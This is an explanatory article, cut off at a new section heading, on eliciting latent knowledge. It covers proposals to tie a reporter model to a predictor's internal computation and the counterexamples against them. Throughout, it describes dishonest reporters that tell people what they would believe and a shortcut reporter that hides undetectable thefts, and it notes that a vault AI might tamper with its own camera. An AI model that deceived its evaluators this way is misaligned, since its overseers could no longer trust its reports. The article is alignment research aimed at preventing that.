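# Tying a Reporter to a Predictor's Internal Causal Structure: Proposals for Eliciting Latent Knowledge and Their Counterexamples

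## The truthful reporter and the human simulator

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in December 2021. In ARC's version, one model, the predictor, forecasts observations, such as what a camera will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People can grade the reporter only on cases they understand, so a reporter that has learned to say what people would believe scores as well as one that tells the truth. One family of proposals is meant to distinguish these two reporters by how each connects to the predictor's computation.

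### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) bases its analysis on a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. No person knows how to work all the actuators, so an AI system does it. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera's observations so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault took those actions. People judge predicted videos as good or bad, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks the action sequence whose predicted video scores best.

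The search can go wrong because some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A few of these protect the diamond, while others let it be taken and leave a fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted video looks equally reassuring either way. Christiano and colleagues concede that more cameras would help, but they do not want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any set of sensors. They also see something unstable in having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

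If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering must figure somewhere in its calculation. In that sense, the predictor has latent knowledge of the theft. The hope is to extract this knowledge by attaching a second output, the reporter, which shares all the computation that goes into working out what is happening, and asking it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A "no" would be reason enough to reject the plan, even if nobody could reconstruct how the theft worked.

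The obvious way to train such a reporter is to start with easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault so clumsily that people can see everything that happens, including its occasional blatant attempts at tampering. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The developers hope it will still answer correctly when a much stronger AI makes the plans.

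### Two reporters in a Bayes net

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned to do, and analyzing that requires an assumption about how the predictor works internally. Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor is a Bayes net, which is a graph of variables, or nodes, where the probability of each node's value depends on the values of its parent nodes. Some nodes may be high-level ("Is the diamond in the room?") and others low-level (the voltage on a particular wire). One node holds the action sequence, and two nodes at the bottom hold the first and second parts of the video. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, computes the joint probability distribution of all the other nodes given those values, and reads off the distribution for the second part.

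The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with different nodes. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the values of their nodes, and use the relevant nodes to answer each question.

Real neural networks are unlikely to be as tidy as a Bayes net, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They still consider this case because they want a training method that works whatever structure the predictor learns, and a Bayes net is one possible structure. They also doubt that an honest reporter would be easier to obtain from a messier network, and the other simple test cases they tried had similar counterexamples.

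The desired reporter in the test case is the direct translator, which computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond, checks which of the human's values covers that position, and sets the human node to that value. It then answers the question as a person would if they had those node values in mind.

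ARC worries about getting a reporter called the human simulator. It carries over only the actions, the first part of the video and the predicted second part, then fills in everything else by running the human's inference on them. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's later call for solutions, describes it as a map that gets the observations right and then infers the hidden structure as a human would. The human simulator ends up with what the human would believe after watching the video, whereas the direct translator ends up with what the human ought to believe.

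Christiano and colleagues also illustrate the contrast in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They have learned to use changes in these counts to recognise objects, such as one of size five that drifts diagonally. To estimate the probability that such an object is at a given place and time, the direct translator looks up the object's pattern of cells and adds the probabilities of all histories in which that pattern is there. The human simulator converts each history into counts, works out what a human would infer from them, and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its history. The two calculations give different answers when the counts are misleading.

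*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction between the truthful reporter and the human simulator to motivate a method for training language models. The method conditions the model on the quality of its oversight during training, to draw out what the model has learned about an ideal evaluator.

### Why the labels do not separate them

The training questions come from episodes that people fully understand. In those episodes what a person would believe and what is true are the same thing, so the two reporters give the same answers. Here is how they respond to "Is the diamond in the room?" in three kinds of episode:

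| Episode | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the video shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft that anyone can spot | Yes | No | No |
| A theft behind tampering that no human could detect | No | No | Yes |

The truthful reporter and the human simulator differ only in the row that nobody can label reliably. On the training data they have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the labels don't determine which of them training will produce.

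Wrong labels make this worse. If a labeller misjudges an episode, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator, which is penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They expect that careful labelling, AI critics that flag possible mistakes, and a willingness to discard suspicious data could push the error rate very low, and they note that a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They see the tie under perfect labels as the more basic obstacle, because more careful labelling can't remove it.

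### The builder and the breaker

They test ideas with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, consisting of a particular predictor and human, in which the strategy might fail. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should find, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead. The builder may object that the case is implausible or inconsistent, and the breaker has to supply more detail on request. If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

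The human simulator is a counterexample to training the reporter on easy questions, so the builder next proposes taking labels from the person operating the vault instead of an onlooker. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan on number 9. The onlooker thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no trace of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything. The direct translator's answer matches the operator's label, but the answer from a reporter that imitates the onlooker does not.

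The breaker replies with a better simulator, which does the best inference it can with human concepts and so in effect checks all hundred weaknesses. It again matches the direct translator on the training data, but it fails later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that uses a property of transistors missing from the human's model of the world. Christiano and colleagues continue the game with AI assistants that teach people new science, and then with a search for the best model of the world that people could adopt, and they find a counterexample to each. They conclude that better data alone will not be enough.

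A counterexample must meet three fairly strict conditions. First, the model must understand the question, and it counts as understanding if it could predict how people would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions about the terms involved. Second, its answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete. Missing a quick swap of the diamond for a fake qualifies. Missing a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because it is unclear what the right answer would be. Third, the model must know better, which is clearest when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event happened. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know" and leave that to human judgment. This matters little for the proposals they examine, because the failures are blatant.

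A successful counterexample in this game shows that a strategy can fail for some possible predictor, but not how often it would fail for the networks that developers train. Christiano and colleagues want a guarantee because they worry that a method that works on AI systems of human ability may fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. Many machine learning researchers they had spoken to were sceptical of theoretical alignment work because they thought it lacked feedback. Christiano and colleagues reply that the game provides feedback, since either side can always demand that the other be more precise. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

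### A formal version

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem mathematically and prove two theorems about it. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node represents a choice by the AI (the agent), and the arrows into it show what the agent can observe when it chooses. A utility node scores the outcome.

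In the running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences all three measurements, but the developers have no record of it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node, and the developers cannot directly reward a correct answer about sunshine.

In this formalism, an agent is a rule that gives a policy (a way of choosing answers) for every possible change to the environment's probabilities. The agent is robustly capable if each of these policies is the best one for the agent's utility.

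The definitions of truthfulness and honesty need two diagrams: M*, which describes the world as it is, and Mᴬ, which describes the world as the agent takes it to be. Let Y be the variable that a question asks about. The answer "y" is truthful if Y = y in the world. It is honest if y is the agent's own best guess, that is, if for every other possible value y′

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes),

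where both probabilities come from Mᴬ. A football referee who follows a linesman's rare wrong call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call.

Friedl and colleagues show, under technical conditions, that if an agent's observations determine the value of Y, then above some threshold of capability its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that highly capable agents must learn the causal structure of their environment. Rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones, provided that somebody can recognise a true answer.

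That somebody is the evaluator, which Friedl and colleagues add to the diagram as a separate node. The evaluator makes its best guess about Y from what it can see, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a generalization of the human simulator in which the evaluator need not be human.

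By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because the evaluator's wrong answer earns the reward. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the verdict it should expect from the evaluator differs from the answer it should expect to be true. Random mistakes do not count, because an agent that cannot foresee them earns the most reward by giving its best guess about the truth.

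In Theorem 5.2 the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in at least one situation outside it. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples without error but would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" then require the same behaviour on every training example but different behaviour on the deceptive code. An agent with the second goal, an evaluation simulator, is fully capable on the training data. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may therefore produce this simulator instead of an honest agent.

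Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either. Given this condition, the theorem's conclusion follows in a few lines, so its significance depends on how many real training methods are indifferent in this sense. The theorem also does not assign a probability to the bad outcome. It would still apply to a method that nearly always produced honest agents for reasons its developers could not establish. The paper's title is therefore broader than its result, which rules out certainty for methods that assess only behaviour and provide no grounds for preferring one capable agent to another.

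Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the humans describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. This sets aside what the Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, called the core difficulty: how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In one way the assumption makes the result more striking, since the simulator remains a possible outcome even when translation is trivial. But it also means that the theorems do not cover a predictor that uses concepts no human has. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

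### Removing the indifference

A developer who wants to escape Theorem 5.2 needs a reason for training to prefer the honest agent that does not come from the graded answers. Christiano and colleagues look for one in a regularizer, a penalty that they add to the reporter's training loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ · R(question, z, θ)

Here z is the latent state (the values of the predictor's internal variables on the given input), θ denotes the reporter's parameters, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 in the paper's pseudocode). If all the labels are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same answer loss, so whichever has the smaller penalty R has the lower total loss. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator's answer loss is lower by some amount g, and the direct translator has the lower total loss only if λ times the amount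 by which its penalty is smaller exceeds g. A good regularizer would therefore also allow for some mistakes in the data.

The simplest candidate for R is a measure of complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, so one might expect the direct translator to be smaller. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, but the dictionary grows with the distance between the predictor's concepts and ours. In the Game of Life, the direct translator must store every cell of the pattern that makes up each object, and these patterns grow faster than the rules people use to predict how objects behave. For large enough objects, the human simulator is the simpler reporter, and a complexity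 penalty selects it.

A more promising difference between the two reporters is which parts of the predictor they use. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, so its answers would still make sense if most of the predictor were rebuilt, as long as the new version represented videos in the same way. The direct translator depends on the computation in between. For example, it might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and if those nodes came to represent something else, its answers would become meaningless. The nodes it reads also tend to come earlier, because the predictor produces the video last, so one early proposal penalizes a reporter for relying on late variables.

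The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds where the contrast is sharpest. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show a safe diamond. The predicted videos are identical, so the human simulator has to give the same answers in both, while the direct translator can tell the worlds apart by the predictor's nodes for the diamond.

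## Penalizing dependence on late steps of the prediction

The human simulator needs the finished video, while the direct translator can often answer from something the predictor computed earlier. A penalty on all the computation behind an answer, including the predictor's part, should therefore be larger for the human simulator.

Such a penalty would remove the indifference that Friedl and colleagues assume in their impossibility theorem. Whether it makes training favor the honest reporter depends on the order of the predictor's computations.

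### Charging the reporter for its own time

Christiano and colleagues first consider a simpler penalty, on the time the reporter itself takes to answer. The human simulator has to run the human's inference over the whole scene to answer even one question, while the direct translator reads off what the predictor has already inferred. A developer would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture and input instead of measuring it with a clock, because gradient descent can work with a calculated penalty.

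The breaker again makes the predictor bigger. If it is a Bayes net with 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may require looking at a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if the reporter does very little with each. The human's net stays the same size. If exact inference in that net is feasible, the human simulator takes the same time however large the predictor is, so it is the faster reporter once the predictor is large enough.

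However, exact inference is not feasible for everything in the world. Inferring the plain text of an encrypted message, for example, would take too much computation. The human simulator therefore has to approximate as well as it can, and a better approximation takes longer, while the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor had to do anyway. This saving may grow with the predictor, but it is hard for the builder to find training questions where it matters. The predictor may be unable to decrypt messages either, in which case neither reporter would answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would give the direct translator a large enough advantage, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

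The post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses the same contest in terms of a speed prior, a preference for programs that run quickly. It disputes the claim that a reporter will always do better by reusing the predictor's net than by mapping that net onto a human's, because the outcome depends on what the prior penalizes, such as circuit depth or program running time. The length of each reporter's description also matters, and without careful adjustment the human imitator could win.

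### Adding the predictor's work to the charge

The penalty on "downstream" variables, as Christiano and colleagues call it, also counts the predictor's computation. For each question, the reporter chooses which of the predictor's activations (the values of its internal variables) to read. If S is the set it chooses, the penalty is

R = C_pred(S) + C_rep(S)

Here C_pred(S) is all the computation the predictor needs to produce the activations in S, including the intermediate steps, and C_rep(S) is the computation the reporter then does to turn them into an answer. Training minimizes the average, over the training questions, of

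answer loss + λ · (C_pred(S) + C_rep(S))

The set S can differ from one question and input to the next. The reporter can read a few activations and use them to decide whether to read more. Since the penalty applies to each question separately, the best reporter answers soonest on average without losing accuracy.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching a question-answering output to every layer of an ordinary neural network and preferring outputs that branch off early. The comparison assumes that the layers follow the causal order of the events they represent, which may not be true.

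The penalty needs both of its terms. If a developer drops C_rep, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and random draws, which take almost no computation, and rederive everything else itself without adding to its penalty. The direct translator would rerun the predictor as far as the diamond's location and the human simulator would rerun it as far as the finished video, but the penalty would be practically zero for both. If the developer drops C_pred instead, only the plain speed penalty remains, and the human simulator can read the finished video without being penalized for the computation that produced it.

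### A version that works from the noise

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give a version with a single charge. Their predictor there is a variational autoencoder, a model that summarizes each scene in a list of hidden numbers, the latent state z. Write "before" and "after" for the two parts of the video. The model has three components:

- **prediction** gives a probability distribution over z from "before" and the vault's actions;
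- **posterior** gives a distribution over z once the model has also seen "after";
- **observation** gives a distribution over "after" from z.

Training rewards the model for decoding the right video from z. It also penalizes the difference between what the model predicts will happen and what it infers happened once it is given the outcome.

The model generates the numbers in z one at a time, and each can depend on those before it:

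zᵢ = fᵢ(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, εᵢ, before, action)

The εᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution and contain all the randomness in the process, so "before", the actions and the full list ε together determine z. The appendix gives the reporter ε in place of z and penalizes it for the time it takes to answer. To get a late number in z, the reporter has to compute the earlier numbers it depends on. C_pred and C_rep become one term, because the reporter now does all the computation. The direct translator also never needs to run the observation component, which the human simulator needs to turn z into a video.

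The published description contains several slips. It describes the method as forcing the *predictor* to depend on the noise variables, but this must mean the reporter, since the predictor already computes z from ε. The function that measures the reporter's time receives ε but passes z to the reporter, so the reporter would get the finished latent state without computing it, which would defeat the purpose. The call to the reporter also omits "before" and the actions, and the code unpacks the noise and the latent state from a sample in the wrong order.

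There is also a more substantive problem. The code takes ε from the posterior, which has seen the second part of the video, but does not give this part to the reporter. The reporter then cannot reconstruct z. Giving it the second part would hand the human simulator exactly what the penalty is meant to make expensive. One repair is to draw z from the posterior and then calculate which noise values would have produced the same z in the prediction component. This is possible when each number in z has a continuous distribution, such as a normal one. With these corrections, each training step goes as follows:

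1. Pick a training episode and have a person who has seen all of it ask a question.
2. Draw z from the posterior, and calculate the noise ε that would have led the prediction component to the same z.
3. Give the reporter the question, ε, "before" and the actions, but neither z nor "after". Record its answer and the time t it takes.
4. Have the person grade the answer, and adjust the reporter to reduce answer loss + λ · t.

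The reporter also needs a way to run the predictor's steps, for instance by calling the prediction component. When the vault is choosing a plan, the second part of the video does not exist yet, so the system draws fresh noise for the reporter to use.

### The screen that rips

The penalty is easiest to picture for a predictor that simulates events in the order they happen. To answer a question about time T, the direct translator needs the simulation only up to T, but the human simulator needs it through the end of the video, because a later clue could change what the human believes about T.

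Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who tampers with the camera and steals the diamond. Long after the robber has gone, the video shows a clue to the theft, such as a rip in a fake screen that the robber put in front of the camera. A person who watches the whole video knows that the diamond is gone, so the episode can be in the training data, and both reporters answer "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?"

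Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the predictor has worked out what happens to the camera after 10 units of computation, where the diamond ends up after 60, and the complete video after 100. Leaving aside the reporters' own computation, the direct translator needs 60 units to answer. The human simulator needs all 100, because it can't tell whether the human will find out until the predictor has simulated the rip.

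If each reporter's penalty is the same in every training episode, the direct translator's total loss is lower by 40λ. It would still have the lower total loss if mistakes in the labels gave the human simulator an advantage of less than 40λ in answer loss. This margin depends on asking about a time well before the end of the video, because for a question about the last frame, the direct translator also has to run nearly the whole simulation.

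In the same example, suppose a bigger predictor needs k times as much computation throughout, the direct translator's own work grows in proportion, to tk, and the human simulator's inference stays fixed at h. The plain speed penalty compares tk with h, so it favours the human simulator once k exceeds h/t. The downstream penalty compares (60 + t)k with 100k + h, so it favours the direct translator at every size as long as t is below 40, meaning that translating takes less computation than simulating the rest of the video. If translating takes more computation than that, the penalty again favours the human simulator once the predictor is large enough.

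### When the human's belief comes first

So far the human simulator has computed the full video before answering, but it could use less computation. Once the predictor is very large, reading each further node takes so much computation that a reporter does better to start with the earliest nodes and stop when the likely improvement in the answer no longer justifies reading more. It can also help to use some computation to look for an argument that the answer is already certain. Such an argument might come from a coarser, faster model of the scene that is sometimes confident enough to settle the question.

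An honest reporter would search for arguments about where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues describe a dishonest reporter that stops sooner: it reports that the diamond is in the room as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that the human will believe it is.

A robber might begin by tampering with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. The robber is very competent and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. At the time of the tampering, the robber may or may not go on to steal the diamond, but it is already certain that the human won't believe it was stolen. The dishonest reporter's answer at this point is that the diamond is safe.

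For training to produce this reporter, the shortcut must help on the training data. Suppose that in a share p of the training episodes someone puts an undetectable loop on the camera but nobody steals the diamond. The labels in these episodes are correct, since people believe the diamond is safe and it is. With the costs from the example, the three reporters give these answers:

| Episode | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shortcut reporter |
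|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering, diamond safe | Yes | Yes, at 60 | Yes, at 100 | Yes, at 60 |
| Theft behind a screen that later rips | Yes | No, at 60 | No, at 100 | No, at 60 |
| Undetectable loop, no theft | Yes, share p | Yes, at 60 | Yes, at 100 | Yes, at 10 |
| Undetectable loop, theft | No | No, at 60 | Yes, at 100 | Yes, at 10 |

In the episode with the screen, the shortcut reporter cannot stop at 10 because the human's belief is still open. It goes on to 60, finds that the diamond has gone, and says "no". This is the right answer, since people notice every theft in the training data. In the episodes with a loop it saves 50. If looking for arguments adds s units on average, its average cost is

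60(1 − p) + 10p + s = 60 − 50p + s

against 60 for the direct translator. The shortcut reporter therefore has the smaller penalty whenever p is greater than s/50. With s = 1, that happens once more than 2% of the training episodes contain a harmless, undetectable loop. The reporter makes no errors in training and later conceals every theft in the bottom row.

Increasing λ does not help, because both reporters have the same answer loss and λ only changes how strongly training favours the one with the smaller penalty. A larger predictor makes the problem worse. If the predictor uses k times as much computation and looking for arguments takes the same amount as before, the threshold for p falls to s/(50k).

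The builder can object that p should be zero because the original plan was to collect data while a weak AI ran the vault, when any tampering was obvious. But people can't search the data for loops they can't detect, and a camera that freezes on an uneventful night would have the same effect. The shortcut can also rely on any other early sign that determines what people will believe. Still, p depends on the data, not the predictor, so a developer has some influence over it. If the shortcut never saves computation in training, searching for it only adds computation, and the penalty counts against the shortcut reporter.

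Christiano and colleagues also describe a faster rule, which is to answer "the diamond is in the room" as soon as the human is very unlikely to be very confident that it is not. Two features of the training favor this rule. First, people ask only questions that they think they can answer without ambiguity, so if they are unlikely to be sure of a "no", then "yes" is the better guess. Second, one of the paper's proposals for coping with faulty labels is to penalize only answers that a person is confident are wrong, so a mistaken "yes" would not be penalized when the human is unsure.

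In the robber's case, the human's belief comes first because the robber decides whether to steal by judging whether anyone would notice. A predictor must therefore work out what people would notice before it can forecast the decision, and a reporter can reuse that work. Christiano and colleagues think some sharing of this kind is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together, since the predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway. They put little weight on preventing it, because the reporter could still build its own model of humans.

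How often such thefts occur after training depends little on p, because the vault's AI searches for plans that get good answers from the reporter. If it considers plans that involve theft, the shortcut reporter gives good answers for exactly those in which people will never discover the tampering. Christiano and colleagues note that the vault might carry out the tampering itself for this reason. A flaw in the reporter that never appeared in training would then affect which plans the vault carries out.

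Other proposals run into the same problem. In its prize results, the Alignment Research Center found "almost exactly the same counterexample" to entries that limited how many activations a reporter reads but let it choose them case by case. Determining what the human will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true.

Another suggestion was to reward the reporter for answers that help a human predict the rest of the video. The Center pointed out that the human simulator does this better than the direct translator, because it has access to the whole predicted video and can describe a world that humans would expect to produce it. Producing such a description also takes more computation than direct translation, so a builder might add a penalty for computation time. That proposal faces the earlier counterexample of a predictor that can detect successful tampering before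 it computes what happened to the diamond.

Other entries hid random parts of the input, so that a human simulator would have to guess whether the video contained a clue. The Center replied with a simulator that gives its best answer under this uncertainty. It assumes that the human will be confident enough for the question to be in the training set, much as the faster stopping rule does.

### Recovering the translator from a bad reporter

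One possible repair is to penalize each reporter for its slowest answer instead of its average. In the example, the shortcut reporter's slowest answer takes 60 units plus the search, so the direct translator receives a slightly lower penalty. The breaker then changes the predictor so that, in the looped episodes, the robber hesitates for a long time and the predictor needs 90 units to work out where the diamond ends up. The direct translator's slowest answer now takes 90 units, while the shortcut reporter still takes 10 in those episodes and about 60 in the others.

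Christiano and colleagues see more promise in what the shortcut reporter must learn. In most episodes it cannot determine the human's belief early in the prediction, so it answers by translating the predictor's knowledge about the diamond. Training has therefore produced a direct translator, but as one part of a reporter that sometimes does something else. They would count this as progress because it would mean finding a task for which direct translation is at least a useful strategy, even if it is not always the best one.

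If the developers knew the shortcut, they could remove it. They would build it into the training themselves and look for a second component that, combined with the shortcut, gives good answers and has a low penalty. In the example, a direct translator as the second component gives an average penalty of 60 − 50p + s. A human simulator that reads the whole video whenever the shortcut does not apply gives 100 − 90p + s. The translator's penalty is lower by 40(1 − p), so training selects the translator. The developers would then discard the shortcut and question the translator directly.

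People generally won't know which shortcuts work, because that depends on the predictor, the data and the people involved. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them through imitative generalization, a method that searches for information that would help people do a task well. Here the task is the one the reporter is trained on, answering the questions with as small a penalty as possible. The information could include a direct translator and a collection of shortcuts. People then use the same information to give true answers instead.

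This plan depends on two things that nobody has established. First, the penalties would have to be good enough that a typical bad reporter contains a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues thought the penalties could plausibly be improved that much, probably in combination with checks that the reporter's answers agree across different inputs, but put the chance below 50%. Second, imitative generalization would have to discover shortcuts at least as well as ordinary gradient descent does. People's background knowledge should help, but the method has to express everything in a form that people can use, which may be less efficient than building it directly into a network. If the method fails to find the best shortcuts, a bad reporter from ordinary training could still have the smaller penalty.

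### Using the penalty in an ensemble

Christiano and colleagues say they would still use the downstream penalty, in the version with noise variables, if someone gave them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different penalties, architectures and data, and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and then fails probably fails by giving the answer a human would give. When the reporters disagree, one that raises an alarm no human would have raised is therefore more likely to be right, even if no other reporter agrees. This reasoning would not hold if the developers trained any of the reporters to raise alarms or simply to differ from the others.

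The alarm rule is safer than requiring the reporters to agree, which some entrants in the prize contest proposed. The Alignment Research Center objected that if training favours certain human simulators, agreement will tend to favour them too. It thought that getting even one direct translator into the ensemble would achieve most of what is needed.

Under the alarm rule, a shortcut reporter does no harm as long as another member of the ensemble detects the theft, but the ensemble misses the theft if every member has learned the same shortcut. Christiano and colleagues would therefore vary the data as well as the penalties. Some reporters would train on a small amount of extremely careful data, and others on questions that take a bad reporter as much computation as possible but are easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They admit they have no good recipe for writing such questions.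 They would also like to train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that the predictor is uncertain how much the human evaluators can detect. The shortcut only works if the reporter can predict early on, with confidence, what people will fail to notice.

### Predictors that contain a learner

The practical plan is meant for predictors that do something like inference in a fixed model, and its designers expect it to fail for large models that carry out learning or planning of their own. For example, a predictor might train a small model during a forecast to simulate the objects in a scene more quickly. This inner model could contain knowledge that exists nowhere else in the predictor. To extract that knowledge, the reporter would have to train an inner reporter for each question it answered, and the inner reporter could be a human simulator.

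Christiano and colleagues do not find it particularly plausible that the downstream penalty would carry over to an inner reporter by itself. The hope is that a reporter with an incentive to rely on early steps would also train its inner reporter to rely on them. But finding the inner reporter takes far more computation than using it to answer, as they explain in a footnote. If training takes a million units of computation, and answering takes 60 for an honest inner reporter and 100 for a human simulator, then a simulator that needs just 0.01% less computation to train uses 100 fewer units in training and only 40 more in answering, so the outer penalty favours the dishonest inner reporter.

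A rough alternative is to have the outer reporter learn to locate the inner model and show it to people during training. People could then apply a solution for eliciting latent knowledge directly to the inner model, but they would first need a solution that works on a predictor with no learner inside it.

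## Restricting which internal variables the reporter may read

A developer can also exploit the difference between the two reporters without penalizing computation. If a reporter can read only a small part of the latent state, and that part is enough to locate the diamond but not to work out the video, the reporter can still translate but can't simulate.

Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed four restrictions of this kind:

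- charge the reporter for each of the predictor's variables that it reads;
- train a second model, the reconstructor, to predict parts of the observations from the same variables the reporter reads, and penalize the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds;
- build the reporter so that it has to do much of its computation while it has seen only a small portion of the state;
- give the reporter a random subset of the variables, and train many reporters on different subsets in the hope that some turn out honest.

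Many entries combined several of these. The Center sorted them by how the variables are chosen. The reporter may choose the variables separately for each input, the developer may fix them in advance, or they may be chosen at random.

### Letting the reporter choose

A reporter that chooses which variables to read has the same freedom as under the downstream penalty. It can fail in nearly the same way, by reading only until it can work out what people will believe.

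Counting variables is in one respect a weaker test than penalizing computation. Under the downstream penalty, a human simulator avoids a large penalty only if the variable that determines the human's belief comes early, because computing a late one requires nearly the whole prediction. Each variable adds one to a simple count, wherever it comes. Suppose the predictor models the people who watch the video, and a single variable near the end represents whether they will notice a theft. A human simulator could answer from that variable alone, while the direct translator might need dozens to locate the diamond.

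The reconstructor makes a simulator pay for access to the video, but a belief about the diamond contains far less information than a video does. To see how much less, measure the penalty in bits, as the information that the variables carry about the video. In training, the correct answer always follows from what the video shows. Any reporter that gets every answer right must therefore read variables for which

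information about the video ≥ information in the answer.

For a yes-or-no question, the right-hand side is at most one bit, and it is the same for both reporters because they give the same answers. Any penalty beyond that comes from other information the variables reveal, which can count against the honest reporter. To establish where the diamond is, it may have to read the movements of everyone in the vault, which reveal much of the video. The variable that records whether viewers will notice a theft reveals little else. The Center's counterexample is that the variables that predict what the human will believe sometimes have the lower penalty.

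The Center noted that this counterexample is technically new, although it has the same structure as the one for the downstream penalty. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to handle the counterexamples already on its list, so it was unclear whether such entries deserved a prize. The ambiguity mattered less because most entries had other components that only a more complex counterexample could defeat.

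### Fixed locations in the Game of Life

The developer can remove some of this freedom by requiring the reporter to be local, which means that its answer to a given question always depends on the same small set of variables. A local reporter can't read one variable when the camera is on a loop and forty when it isn't, so its set has to be large enough for every training episode. A human simulator then has to read every part of the video where a clue might appear, unless the predictor already contains a record of what viewers will believe.

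This can work well in the Game of Life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead in the next step. After each observation, the predictor discards the grid histories that do not fit it and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

In Christiano and colleagues' example, the humans see only the count for each block of cells. They describe what is there using five familiar types of object. A "D", for instance, has five cells and moves diagonally, while an "E" has 13 and moves horizontally or vertically. Anything more confusing goes into one of two catch-all categories, Active and Stable.

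A question of the form "What is the probability that this place contains a D at this time?" specifies the location and time to check. A glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally, fits into a three-by-three square, so the direct translator needs to check only nine cells in each history, and they are the same nine whatever else is happening in the grid. The human simulator has to reconstruct the counts that the humans would see, and a single count for a single step depends on a million cells.

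Other questions need larger sets, which are still fixed:

| Question | Cells the direct translator reads in each history |
|---|---|
| Is there a D at this place and time? | 9 |
| Where will the D at location (4, 10) be four steps later? | 121 |
| How many Es are in the box from (3, 3) to (150, 200) at step 95? | 29,304 |
| Where will the D at location (4, 10) be 1,000 steps later? | about 4 million |

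Each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours, so influence can travel at most one cell per step. In the questions about a moving D, this means the D must lie within an 11-by-11-cell square after four steps. After 1,000 steps the square is about 2,000 cells wide, and restricting the reporter to it achieves very little. A fixed location is therefore useful mainly for questions about a definite place and time.

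The advantage also depends on what the predictor stores. If it stored each block's count as a separate variable, the human simulator could read one variable instead of a million. Christiano and colleagues point out that checking for an object takes work proportional to the number of cells in its pattern, and they assume that human observations become coarser as these patterns grow. For large enough objects, the direct translator could then need more variables than the simulator, even though it could still locate the relevant ones.

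### Facts with no fixed address

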